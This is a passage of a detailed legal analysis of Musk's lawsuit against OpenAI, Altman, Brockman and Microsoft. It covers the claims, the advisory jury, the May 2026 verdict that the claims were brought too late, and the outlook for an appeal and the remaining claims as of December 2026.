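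The hospital example fit Musk's case poorly, because research on one disease is a small part of what a hospital does, whereas developing AI for the public benefit was everything OpenAI did. A donor who intended no conditions would have described his gift in much the same way. Musk's better argument was that his terms limited how OpenAI could pursue its purpose. OpenAI could stop publishing its research or let insiders profit and still be an AI laboratory.

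Musk had only emails and OpenAI's own founding statements to support those terms. In January the judge had relied partly on *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, a 2005 case about a donor who endowed a chair in cardiothoracic surgery with conditions attached. If UCLA did not meet them, the chair was to move to another medical school. The case helped Musk establish that a donor could sue, but he had no comparable document setting out his conditions.

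Musk's main evidence of a breach, if jurors found that a trust existed, was the 2023 agreement that gave Microsoft more rights to OpenAI's technology and a greater share of its profits. He also pointed to the shares that insiders received, worth about $30 billion for Brockman and $7 billion for Sutskever, and to OpenAI's deals with companies in which Altman and Brockman had invested. One document in the January order was particularly useful to him. It showed that Altman had shared restructuring plans with Microsoft in February 2022, and that one aim of the plans was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". In tax law, private benefit means a charity's assets serving private interests. But the nonprofit kept formal control, so the document is better evidence of what Altman was considering than of a breach.

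OpenAI's strongest answer was that the nonprofit had become one of the richest charities in the world, with assets of about $200 billion. According to Bloomberg Law, Molo replied in his closing argument that a bank robber who takes $1 million cannot defend himself by saying he left $100 million behind. The comparison leaves out OpenAI's argument that the nonprofit would have had very little without Microsoft's investment. Still, a trust commits property to a purpose, and a charity can grow rich while abandoning that purpose. The nonprofit's wealth was therefore a better argument about the remedy than about whether OpenAI had breached a trust.

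The charitable trust claim also made AI safety relevant to the trial. OpenAI had tried to exclude Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Musk had hired as an expert, partly because he had no opinion on OpenAI's safety practices. Gonzalez Rogers held in her order of 25 March that his evidence could help jurors decide whether OpenAI had breached its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. She let him testify that AI carries substantial risks unless more work is done on controlling it, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue AGI anyway. She excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic, because he had cited other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction without analysing them.

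### Unjust enrichment

To prove unjust enrichment, Musk had to show that the defendants had received a benefit at his expense and that keeping it would be unfair. When the claim survived in May 2025, Piedmont Exedra's *Judge's ruling gives Musk green light to press forward* described it similarly.

The OpenAI nonprofit had clearly received a benefit, roughly $38 million in cash and rent. The case against the other defendants was less direct, because Altman and Brockman had not received Musk's donations and OpenAI Group PBC did not exist until five years after his last payment. Musk needed jurors to trace his money from the nonprofit into its research, then into the for-profit business, and finally into the value of people's shares. Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed the same claim against Microsoft because Microsoft had received nothing directly from Musk, and that reasoning seems to favor Altman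 and Brockman too.

Musk had based the claim on an implied agreement that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, so he had to persuade jurors that he and the founders had shared that understanding, but not that anyone had lied. OpenAI could answer that the nonprofit still existed and controlled the company.

This claim normally returns a benefit to the person who provided it, but Musk had promised to take no money. The nonprofit was also a defendant, so the claim could bring it money only if Musk won against Altman, Brockman or the for-profit company.

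### The claim against Microsoft

To win against Microsoft, Musk had to prove that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, and that Microsoft knew about the breach and gave OpenAI substantial help. In January the judge called this claim aiding and abetting a breach of fiduciary duty. By April OpenAI was calling it aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust, which is the name on the verdict form.

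This kind of liability is secondary. Gonzalez Rogers explained in March that a defendant who knowingly helps commit a wrong is liable for it, even if someone else did most of it. Microsoft could therefore be liable for aiding a breach of trust only if jurors decided that OpenAI had committed one.

The evidence about Microsoft's knowledge was mixed. Besides Kevin Scott's 2018 email about OpenAI's donors, Musk had notes of an October 2020 meeting at which Microsoft executives discussed not wanting "to get caught up in something". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, commented there that the company needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai". Microsoft could point to its 2019, 2021 and 2023 investment agreements, since OpenAI stated in each that the deal would not breach its obligations to anyone else. It could also point to OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption,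 which did not mention an agreement with Musk.

The notes suggest that Microsoft expected Musk to object, though they do not show that it knew his gifts came with binding terms. But statements like OpenAI's are routine in large investments, and Microsoft could not safely rely on them if it had reason to think they were false.

Microsoft still had a great deal of money at stake even though the judge had dismissed the separate unjust enrichment claim against it. As The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026) notes, she allowed Musk to seek Microsoft's gains as a remedy for aiding and abetting instead. In March she cited *American Master Lease v. Idanta Partners*, a 2014 case in which a California appeals court held that investors who had helped a company's founders violate their duties could be required to give up their profits on the company's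 stock.

### What Musk no longer had to prove

The four claims rested on much the same account of OpenAI but required different proof. The table compares them as Musk brought them, with the remedies each type of claim can support in principle.

| | Fraud | Constructive fraud | Breach of charitable trust | Unjust enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise or duty | Altman's and Brockman's promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit | A special duty owed to Musk | A duty to use his gifts for the purpose he attached to them | An implied agreement that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit |
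| State of mind | No intention of keeping the promise when making it | No intent to deceive needed | No intent to deceive needed | No intent to deceive needed |
| Musk's reliance | Required, and it had to be justifiable | Required | Not required, but he had to have given for a specific purpose | Not required |
| Who is harmed | Musk | Musk | The charitable purpose, and the public it serves | Musk, as the source of the benefit |
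| Possible remedies | Compensation, disgorgement, punitive damages | Compensation and disgorgement; punitive damages only for serious misconduct | Return of property or gains to the charity; court orders controlling its use | Return of the benefit or of gains made from it |
| Time limit | Three years | Normally three years | Three years | Two years |

After the withdrawal, Musk no longer had to prove that Altman or Brockman had lied, or what either man privately intended in 2017. He also did not have to show that he kept paying because he believed their assurances, which his testimony about feeling swindled had made difficult. Finally, he did not have to establish the special duty that constructive fraud required.

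Musk still had to prove what the parties had understood when he gave the money, so the emails remained central. For the trust claim, jurors would consider Altman's message that he was "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure" as evidence of the terms on which OpenAI took Musk's money, rather than as the possible lie it had been in the fraud claim.

Relying on a trust instead of fraud helped Musk in one respect. He had made most of his donations before the assurances of September 2017, so those assurances could not have prompted them, but a trust could cover all $38 million if he had attached a purpose to the money from the start. The emails and founding documents of 2015 therefore mattered more to the remaining claims than to the fraud claim.

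Brockman's notes also stayed relevant, because jurors could treat a wish to make billions as a sign that OpenAI's leaders had put private gain ahead of the charity. Musk's own suspicions were still a problem for him, because jurors would decide whether he had sued in time.

Musk could no longer win punitive damages by the time he dropped the fraud claims, because Gonzalez Rogers had ruled against them in late March. She had called them "unlikely" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), dated 16 March, but had prepared for the possibility. If jurors had to consider punitive damages, the defendants were to have their financial records in court in a sealed envelope, and witnesses who could explain the records were to be available at 30 minutes' notice. She barred any mention of a party's wealth outside that phase of the trial.

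### Legal and equitable claims

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law". The phrase reflects a division in eighteenth-century English courts. Courts of law mostly awarded money, and juries decided the facts. In the Court of Chancery, judges sat without juries and applied a body of rules called equity. They enforced trusts and ordered people to do things or stop doing them.

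American federal courts merged law and equity in 1938, but judges still have to decide whether a claim is legal or equitable, because a party has a right to a binding jury verdict only on a legal claim. They compare the claim with its eighteenth-century equivalents and, more importantly, ask whether the remedy is legal or equitable. Breach of trust is traditionally equitable, and fraud is usually legal when the victim wants compensation. Unjust enrichment can be either.

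When the parties agreed in March 2025 to an early trial, they postponed deciding whether a jury or the judge would hear it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI and Musk agree to fast tracked trial over for-profit shift*. Three weeks later Gonzalez Rogers set a jury trial for spring 2026, as Reuters' *Musk and OpenAI jury trial to begin in spring next year* (2025) reported. That did not settle which issues the jury would have the power to decide.

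Musk wanted disgorgement to count as a legal remedy. In a joint statement before the pretrial conference, quoted in OpenAI's filing of 10 April, he argued that he was seeking a sum of money for a benefit the defendants had received "from him", rather than a specific piece of property. His wording matches a passage in *Great-West Life v. Knudson*, a 2002 Supreme Court decision that distinguishes legal from equitable restitution. But the Court also noted that an accounting for profits, the older remedy closest to disgorgement, is equitable, so the decision helped him less than the passage suggests.

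In the same statement, Musk argued that he had "no adequate remedy at law", which plaintiffs normally say when they want an equitable remedy. He may have been arguing in the alternative, in case the judge rejected his main position, but the two arguments are hard to reconcile.

Recent decisions also went against Musk. In *Rearden LLC et al v. The Walt Disney Company et al*, a copyright case in the Northern District of California, the same federal district as Musk's case, the judge held that disgorgement of profits is equitable and that Rearden had no right to a jury on it. He offered an advisory jury instead. The Ninth Circuit upheld that approach in *Rearden, LLC v. Walt Disney Pictures* (2025), finding that the Copyright Act gives no right to a jury on this remedy. The Rearden decisions did not settle Musk's case because his claims arose under California law, but in March Gonzalez Rogers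 similarly classed his $134 billion claim as equitable.

A fraud claim for ordinary compensation could have given the jury more power. Under *Beacon Theatres v. Westover*, a 1959 Supreme Court decision, a jury must normally decide the facts that legal and equitable claims share before the judge rules on the equitable ones, and the judge must then follow its findings. The jury's findings could therefore have bound Gonzalez Rogers on what Altman and Brockman had promised Musk, and perhaps on when he discovered that they had broken their word. The dates rule out Musk's withdrawal of the fraud claims as her reason for making the jury advisory.

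### When the jury became advisory

In mid-March, Gonzalez Rogers seems to have expected the jury's verdict on liability to be binding. Bloomberg Law reported that at the hearing on 13 March she described only the jury's finding on money as probably advisory. In her order three days later, she asked jurors to decide whether Musk had sued in time, without calling their answer advisory, and said she would not split the trial.

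Musk's change of remedies on 7 April undercut his argument that he was seeking payment for a benefit the defendants had received from him. He now mainly wanted orders to restructure OpenAI and remove its leaders, which are clearly equitable remedies. He seems to have expected a separate stage before the judge, since he promised not to seek a personal benefit "either at trial or in equitable proceedings afterwards", according to Law360's *Musk Wants Altman Out, Not To Boost 'Himself Personally'*.

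On Monday 13 April the judge abruptly closed a hearing in the case to the public and afterwards indicated that she might split the trial after all. Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026) linked this to Musk's new remedies. On Thursday all the parties accepted her proposal. In a joint filing quoted in MLex's *Musk, OpenAI, Microsoft agree to bifurcate looming US trial on for-profit conversion* (2026), they agreed that the jury in the liability phase should sit "on an advisory basis for all counts". Berg's *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* (2026) also attributes the proposal to the judge. She ordered the split late on Friday 17 April, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026).

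The judge dismissed the fraud claims a week later, so fraud and constructive fraud were formally still in the case when the jury became advisory, and the phrase "for all counts" covered them. The date of Musk's proposed jury instructions is uncertain, so he may have told the other side by 16 April that he was thinking of dropping these claims. But the change in his remedies came first and explains the judge's proposal well even without the withdrawal.

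If the two decisions were linked, Musk's agreement to an advisory jury probably influenced his withdrawal of the fraud claims, rather than the reverse. He had his best case for a binding verdict on fraud, but keeping those claims no longer offered that advantage once he had agreed to an advisory jury on every count.

Rule 39(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge use an advisory jury when the parties have no right to a jury. It also allows a binding jury trial if the parties consent, but here they agreed to an advisory jury. Under Rule 52, the judge must still make her own findings of fact, so Gonzalez Rogers could reject the verdict, though she told the parties she would probably follow it.

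Advisory juries are rare. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that using one could make the outcome appear more legitimate, but that its verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. An appeals court reviews the judge's decision instead.

### Two phases and eight questions

In the first phase, nine jurors with no alternates would hear evidence about liability and try to reach unanimous answers. The judge planned to sit from Monday to Thursday, between 8.30 a.m. and 1.40 p.m. She gave Musk and the OpenAI defendants 24 hours each for their cases, including opening and closing arguments, and gave Microsoft eight.

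If Musk proved a claim, the judge would decide remedies in the second phase without the jury, according to both Local News Matters and Mekelburg and Burnson. The MLex summary of 16 April describes the jury as giving an advisory opinion on remedies, but the sentence it quotes from the joint filing refers only to the liability phase, which fits the other two reports better. Daily Journal's *Remedies phase in OpenAI charitable trust trial begins Monday* (2026) reported that the judge would begin hearing the remedies phase on 18 May, out of the jurors' sight, while they deliberated.

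The verdict form contained eight questions. According to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict* (2026), those on the statute of limitations came first and could make the rest unnecessary. Chakraborty's summary allows a fairly confident reconstruction. Question 1 was whether Musk had brought the charitable trust claim too late, and Question 3 was the same for unjust enrichment. Questions 2 and 4 were presumably whether he had proved those claims. Two similar questions about Microsoft, and one on each of two further defences, would bring the total to eight.

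The defendants also raised laches and unclean hands. Laches bars a claim when the plaintiff has waited unreasonably long and the delay has harmed the defendant. It traditionally applies only to equitable claims, and it let the defendants argue delay even if Musk had met the statutory deadline. Under unclean hands, a plaintiff can lose because of his own serious misconduct in the matter he is suing over.

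Jurors who answered yes to both Question 1 and Question 3 had to skip everything else, including the questions about Microsoft. This was probably because Musk added Microsoft three months after suing OpenAI, and the same three-year limit applied to the trust claim and the aiding and abetting claim. If he had been too late to sue OpenAI for breaching a trust, he would almost certainly have been too late to sue Microsoft for aiding the breach.

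## The trial, the verdict on lateness and the appeal, from 27 April 2026

Jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, three days after the judge dismissed the fraud claims. In his opening statement, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jurors that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity". William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, answered that Musk "didn't get his way at OpenAI" and had sued only after founding a competitor, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Savitt also hinted at the lateness defence that would decide the case, saying "It's too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor" (Time, 2026).

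### Deception in a trial without a fraud claim

Musk no longer had to prove that anyone had lied to him, but he continued to say that he had been deceived. He testified first, from 28 to 30 April. At the end of the second week, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026) reported that he had portrayed himself as an altruist "who was duped". By the closing arguments, according to Bloomberg Law, the accusation was still that its leaders had hoped to get rich later by turning OpenAI into a profit-driven business with Microsoft's billions. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) quoted the judge as saying that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe".

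Musk also had a legal reason to keep saying that Altman and Brockman had misled him. He had sued in 2024 over events that began in 2017, and he had to justify the delay. If they had misled him about what was happening at OpenAI, he could say that he had no way of knowing sooner. Evidence of their dishonesty could help him show that he had sued in time, even though it was no longer part of any claim.

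Musk traced the promise back to 2015. In text messages that year, Altman asked him to donate $30 million over five years. Musk replied that they should discuss governance, because he was worried about funding a project that might later go astray. Within weeks, Altman told him of plans for a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). This exchange suited the charitable trust claim better than Altman's September 2017 email did, because it came before the donations and Altman was responding to Musk's worry. But Musk had asked to discuss governance without naming a structure that OpenAI was bound to keep.

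Altman and Brockman gave the jury a different account of the break. They said Musk had demanded control of OpenAI and, when they refused, stopped funding it, tried to make it part of Tesla and eventually left it for dead. They said he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started xAI, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

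Musk's own account of his departure may have hurt him. Daily Journal reported him as saying that he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and would not grant him a fair share of the equity. If the reporter's paraphrase is accurate, Musk told the jurors that he had known by February 2018 what the others wanted to do. That would make it hard for him to say that the for-profit arm surprised him. It would also suggest that he had objected to his share of a for-profit rather than to having one.

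Molo questioned Brockman about the journal entry in which Brockman had called it "morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk. In a fraud trial, Molo would have needed the entry to show that Brockman had lied. With the fraud claims withdrawn, he could use it to support the more modest point that Brockman understood what the founders owed the charity and its donor.

Musk's lawyers relied on later events to attack Altman. They presented hours of testimony about the OpenAI board's decision to remove him in November 2023, citing a lack of candor, and his return soon afterward with Microsoft's support. They also told jurors that Altman held stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies such as the energy firm Helion and the chipmaker Cerebras, which have since made multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI. The jurors could reasonably trust Altman less after hearing this, but it was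 very weak evidence of what he had intended in 2017. The board also removed Altman about a year after Musk said he had discovered the wrong, so the removal could not explain why Musk had not noticed it sooner.

Three other witnesses could testify about what Musk had known or what conditions he had set. Jared Birchall, Musk's money manager, testified after him and answered questions about restrictions on the donations. He was an obvious person to ask because he had handled Musk's payments and Musk had no gift agreement to show the jury.

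Shivon Zilis had sat on OpenAI's board until 2023 and had children with Musk, a fact they kept private until a news report in 2022. These ties made it hard for Musk to claim that he had been cut off from people who understood OpenAI's affairs, though jurors could not simply assume that he knew whatever she knew.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified on 11 May that Musk had never told him that Microsoft's investments violated any terms or commitments. This helped Microsoft, which could be liable only if it knew about a breach. On lateness, the testimony could help either side, because Musk's silence might mean that he had not yet realised anything was wrong, or that he did not think his donations came with terms Microsoft could violate. But Musk had written publicly in September 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

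### Counting back from the filing dates

A claim is late if the limitation period ran out before the plaintiff sued. The simplest test is to count back the length of that period from the filing date and check whether the period had already started by the earlier date. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court on 5 August 2024, and added Microsoft on 14 November 2024.

| Claim | Defendants | Musk sued on | Time limit | Late if the clock started before |
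|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI nonprofit, Altman, Brockman | 5 August 2024 | Three years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | The same three and OpenAI's for-profit company | 5 August 2024 | Two years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting | Microsoft | 14 November 2024 | Three years | 14 November 2021 |
| Fraud and constructive fraud (withdrawn) | OpenAI nonprofit, Altman, Brockman | 5 August 2024 | Three years | 5 August 2021 |

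MLex's summary of the verdict form gives August 2021 as the date for all the claims except those against Microsoft. That is right for the charitable trust claim, but the date for unjust enrichment should be August 2022, because that claim had a two-year limit, as FindLaw's article on the verdict confirms.

Musk had first sued in February 2024, but a plaintiff who withdraws a lawsuit generally cannot use its filing date for a new one. If he could have used that date, each cutoff for OpenAI, Altman and Brockman would have been about five months earlier. His claims would probably still have been late, since much of the evidence about what he knew dates from 2017 to 2020.

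### When the clock started

The time limit for suing normally starts when the defendant has committed the wrong and it has caused harm. California makes an exception for a wrong that the victim could not reasonably have known about. The time limit then starts when he discovers the wrong, or when he would have discovered it if he had been reasonably careful.

In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly*, a 1988 case about injuries from a pregnancy drug, California's supreme court held that this exception delays the start of the limitation period only until the plaintiff suspects, or has reason to suspect, that someone has wronged him. The period then starts even if he lacks proof or the specific facts he would need to win, and he has until it ends to look for them.

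Musk argued both that the breach had not happened before August 2021 and that, until then, he had no good reason to suspect it. To save his charitable trust claim, he had to persuade jurors of at least one of these. Showing only that he learned something important in 2022 was not enough.

OpenAI argued that the events happened early, pointing out that Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it set up its for-profit arm in 2019. The defendants added that OpenAI had spent his donations years before the cutoff. This was a good answer to the idea that a breach continued into 2023, because a charity cannot misuse money it no longer has. Musk could reply that his money had paid for research and that OpenAI still owned the results.

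Musk placed the breach in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion. Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. The comparison suited Musk's position on timing because there is nothing wrong with a museum having a gift shop. Musk could therefore admit that he had known about the for-profit arm since 2019 and still argue that the breach came in 2023.

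Daily Journal reported that Musk argued the 2023 investment removed OpenAI's profit caps. The agreement still had a cap for Microsoft, but it was to rise every year. Law360 puts the increase at 20% a year, which would double the cap in just under four years. Musk could fairly call that a much weaker limit than the fixed caps of 2019 and 2021, but the agreement did not remove the cap.

He also weakened this argument by complaining about what OpenAI did in 2019. At trial he accused it of moving intellectual property and employees from the nonprofit to the for-profit company in exchange for equity. If that was a breach of trust, it happened more than two years before the cutoff, so he needed the exception for late discovery for this part of his case. He had some support for it, because in January Gonzalez Rogers had found no evidence that Altman told Musk about the transfer of intellectual property.

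Musk's date for discovering the alleged fraud varied. When he opposed summary judgment, he said he discovered its full extent in 2023. Law360 reported that at trial he put the discovery in late 2022, after Microsoft's $10 billion deal, although Microsoft did not make that investment until January 2023. FindLaw's article also puts it in 2022, and links it to his learning that OpenAI had a $20 billion valuation. Any date after 5 August 2022 would have put every claim within the limitation period, so the differences did not affect timeliness, but they may have affected whether jurors believed him.

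OpenAI offered evidence that Musk knew about the change in its structure by 2021. Documents that came out before trial also supported this, and his public remark about Microsoft in 2020 was probably the most damaging evidence. He wrote that Microsoft had captured OpenAI, a charity he had funded, so he had reason to suspect that it had strayed from its purpose, whether or not he had seen the contract.

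In a two-page order in July 2025, Gonzalez Rogers struck 16 of OpenAI's defences, which Musk had attacked for offering "neither legal authority nor factual allegations", as Law360 reported at the time. OpenAI could still argue that Musk had sued too late. It did so in its motion for summary judgment that October, the judge ruled in January that jurors should decide the question, and she put it at the top of the verdict form in May. If the July order did cover lateness, OpenAI must have been able to restore the defence, which judges often allow when the only fault is in how it was pleaded.

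### The verdict of 18 May

The evidence on liability ended on Thursday 14 May, and the jurors began deliberating at 8.30 a.m. on Monday 18 May. *Jurors in Musk-OpenAI trial in US face tough call* (Swift, 2026) had predicted that the limitation questions would make the jurors grapple with "two seemingly improbable assertions" from the testimony. They finished by 10.23 a.m., according to Michigan Public.

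Gonzalez Rogers had started hearing evidence on remedies while the jury deliberated. C. Paul Wazzan, Musk's damages expert, had been testifying for about an hour when the clerk interrupted to tell the judge the jury had a verdict.

All nine jurors agreed that Musk had brought both the charitable trust claim and the unjust enrichment claim too late. They answered two of the eight questions on the verdict form, as MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) confirms, and then skipped the rest, following the form's instructions. Daily Journal incorrectly wrote that they did not get past the first question.

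The jury was advisory, so its verdict had no force until the judge accepted it, which she did at once. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, adding that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it and that she had been prepared to dismiss the claims on the spot. She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft, which the jurors had not reached, and said she would issue a brief written ruling. She told the lawyers that the case was "an important issue to be tried", according to *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

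The speed of the verdict suggests that the jurors did not find it difficult to decide whether Musk had sued too late, but the verdict form also let them finish without discussing whether there was a charitable trust, which would have taken much longer. The notes they sent to the judge during the trial give no clue to their reasoning. Swift (2026), in *US OpenAI jurors' AI concerns revealed*, found that none concerned the statute of limitations. The jurors asked about the technology and business of AI, and about OpenAI's founders.

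Some reports said the jury had found more than it did. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reported that the jury had found Musk aware of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021. FindLaw's article put his awareness before 2021. But the jurors only answered yes when asked whether the claims were too late. They did not have to name or agree on a date or an event. One juror could have thought Musk knew everything he needed to know in 2019, and another that he should have started asking questions in 2020.

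Law360 also overstated the verdict in its opening sentence, which said the jury "cleared" OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust. The jurors did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a trust, whether anyone had breached it, whether Microsoft had helped breach it, or whether anyone had been unjustly enriched. They also did not decide whether Altman or Brockman had misled Musk in 2017.

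OpenAI's other defences also went undecided, including its argument that Musk had unclean hands because he had tried to hire away its employees for a rival AI business. Gonzalez Rogers may have had some sympathy for this argument. With the jury out of the room, she had called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was warning about the dangers of OpenAI's for-profit structure while building his own for-profit AI company.

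### Whether the fraud claims would have been late too

Nobody ruled on whether the fraud claims were late, so any answer is an inference. They probably were, and the fraud claim may have been even harder to defend as timely than the charitable trust claim.

California's limit of three years from discovery would have put the cutoff for the fraud claims at 5 August 2021, the same as for the charitable trust claim. The verdict on that claim is therefore a better guide to whether the fraud claims would have been too late than the verdict on unjust enrichment, which had a cutoff a year later.

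The fraud and charitable trust claims depend on different discoveries. A donor who learns that a charity has set up a business may conclude that it has broken its promise, but he has not yet learned that the people who made the promise were lying. Musk could have argued that he knew about the for-profit arm in 2019 but had no reason to doubt that Altman and Brockman had been sincere in 2017. This argument is reasonable, and the jury's answer on charitable trust does not strictly rule it out.

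But suspicion is enough to start the limitations period, and Musk had testified that in 2017 he began to suspect he was "being swindled". This testimony is much more damaging to a fraud claim than to a claim for breach of trust. OpenAI was still only a nonprofit in 2017, so his suspicion could not have started the period for a breach that had not happened yet, but a swindle is exactly what he later alleged as fraud. Even if the assurances of September 2017 had eased his suspicion, his 2020 remark about Microsoft suggests that it had returned.

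Musk treated Microsoft's 2023 investment as a new breach of trust, but he also could not have treated it as a new fraud. Brockman's notes were the best evidence of intent, but they could not have helped him with timing either. He obtained them only after he had sued, so they cannot have alerted him to the alleged fraud.

The constructive fraud claim might have been slightly easier to defend as timely. California courts expect less vigilance from a plaintiff when the defendant owed him a special duty, because he was entitled to trust the defendant. This excuses a failure to become suspicious, but it does not help much once the plaintiff has said under oath that he was suspicious.

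### The "calendar technicality"

Musk responded on X that the judge and jury "never actually ruled on the merits of the case, just on a calendar technicality". He wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by stealing a charity, and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" He promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, because the verdict would set "a precedent to loot charities". He also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury "as a fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

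He was right that nobody had ruled on the merits. Molo made the same point more soberly, telling Daily Journal that there was no finding on breach of charitable trust and that he thought the evidence of a breach was strong.

Savitt answered that the decision was "not a technical decision, it's a substantive one". He said the jury had found that Musk held back his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor he could not beat in the marketplace. The jury had decided that Musk was late, but it was not asked why, so it made no finding about his motive. Savitt went even further when he said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were "not facts".

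*Elon Musk vows to appeal after losing his lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) includes a better reply to Musk, which is that time limits are a cornerstone of American law. They exist largely because evidence gets worse with age, as this case illustrates. Jurors had to work out what people meant in emails almost nine years old, with help from witnesses who by then had billions of dollars and their reputations at stake. To apply the limit, the jurors also had to decide what Musk had known or should have known, not just count days, and he had spent three days on the stand giving them his side.

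The "fig leaf" accusation does not fit the history of the case well. Gonzalez Rogers could have ended the charitable trust and fraud claims for lateness in May 2025 and again in January 2026, but she left the matter to a jury both times. Musk had also agreed in April to an advisory jury for every claim.

His fear of a precedent is overstated too. A trial court verdict does not bind other courts, and this one decided only what one donor knew and when. It also does not stop the state from suing, since California's attorney general generally has ten years to sue over a charitable trust. Only the appeal could produce a binding precedent about how long donors have to sue.

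### What an appeal would have to show

Because the jury was advisory, the Ninth Circuit would review the judge's findings rather than the verdict. It would not hear the witnesses again or decide for itself whom to believe. Under Rule 52 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, it could set aside her findings of fact only if they were "clearly erroneous". The Supreme Court explained in *Anderson v. Bessemer City*, a 1985 discrimination case, that when the evidence permits two views, a trial judge's choice between them cannot be clear error.

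This is a serious obstacle for Musk. When he learned of the alleged breach is a question of fact, and in January Judge Gonzalez Rogers had described the two sides' accounts as competing narratives that a jury could resolve either way. That description got Musk to trial, but it would count against him on appeal. DW and Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the judge suggested after the verdict that an appeal would be difficult for this reason.

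Musk would have a better chance arguing an error of law, because appeals courts decide legal questions afresh. Two days after the verdict, Subburam (2026), in *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense*, an analysis written with the help of an AI tool, asked how obvious it was that Musk had sued too late. Musk's most promising argument is probably one he raised before trial, that the breaches were continuing. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions*, a 2013 dispute over charges on leased copiers, California's supreme court held that for some repeated wrongs, each one starts a new time limit for suing. If every major deal with Microsoft was a separate breach, Musk sued in time over the 2023 deal, whatever he knew in 2019.

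Even if he won on that point, the rule in *Aryeh* would allow him to recover only for wrongs within the limitation period, which would exclude the 2019 restructuring. He would still have to prove that there was a charitable trust.

The judge's written ruling also matters on appeal, because she has to make her own findings. If she wrote only that she accepted the verdict, Musk could ask the Ninth Circuit to send the case back for a proper explanation, but she could then give one and reach the same result.

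### The position in December 2026

Within hours of the verdict, Musk said he would appeal. The headline of The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) implies that he had already filed the appeal, but the article reports only that he said he would. An appeal begins with a notice of appeal, normally filed within 30 days of a final judgment. Press coverage up to early December 2026 does not show that Musk has filed a notice or that Gonzalez Rogers has entered final judgment on the claims she dismissed, and it mentions no appeal briefs.

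Musk may have to wait to appeal, because a substantial part of *Musk v. Altman* was still open after the trial. When a judge has decided only some of the claims in a lawsuit, the losing side usually cannot appeal until she has dealt with the others. Under Rule 54(b), she can enter final judgment early on the decided claims, but only if she expressly finds no good reason for delay.

The largest part is the competition case. In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers put the antitrust claims on hold indefinitely (Atkins, 2025, *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*). Eight claims about competition were still pending when the trial ended, and xAI had also kept its part of a federal false advertising claim. The judge said one thing she had taken from the trial was that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry". Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts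 remain about US antitrust claims*, thought this remark would not make the antitrust claims easier to prove.

OpenAI also has claims against Musk. It countersued in April 2025, accusing him of using lawsuits, social media and press statements to harm its work and help xAI. OpenAI called this a "years-long harassment campaign", according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI also alleged that his $97.4 billion offer for its assets in February 2025 was a sham meant to disrupt its fundraising.

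Musk asked the judge to dismiss OpenAI's counterclaims, and on 12 August 2025 she refused, without deciding whether OpenAI's allegations were true. Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reported the ruling but misprinted the offer as $97.3 million. In the same order, the judge permanently dismissed three claims that Musk had tried to fix, including the two for racketeering.

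The verdict form contained no questions about OpenAI's counterclaims, so the jury did not decide them. The counterclaims depend on the accusation that Musk was using the courts to damage a competitor. Savitt treated that accusation as settled on 18 May, but OpenAI will have to prove it if the counterclaims reach trial.

On 1 July 2026 MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers had appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to help the two sides settle. His assignment covers the antitrust claims, any counterclaims, and "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment". The last category could include the claims Musk lost in May, if the judge has not entered judgment on them. No settlement has been reported.

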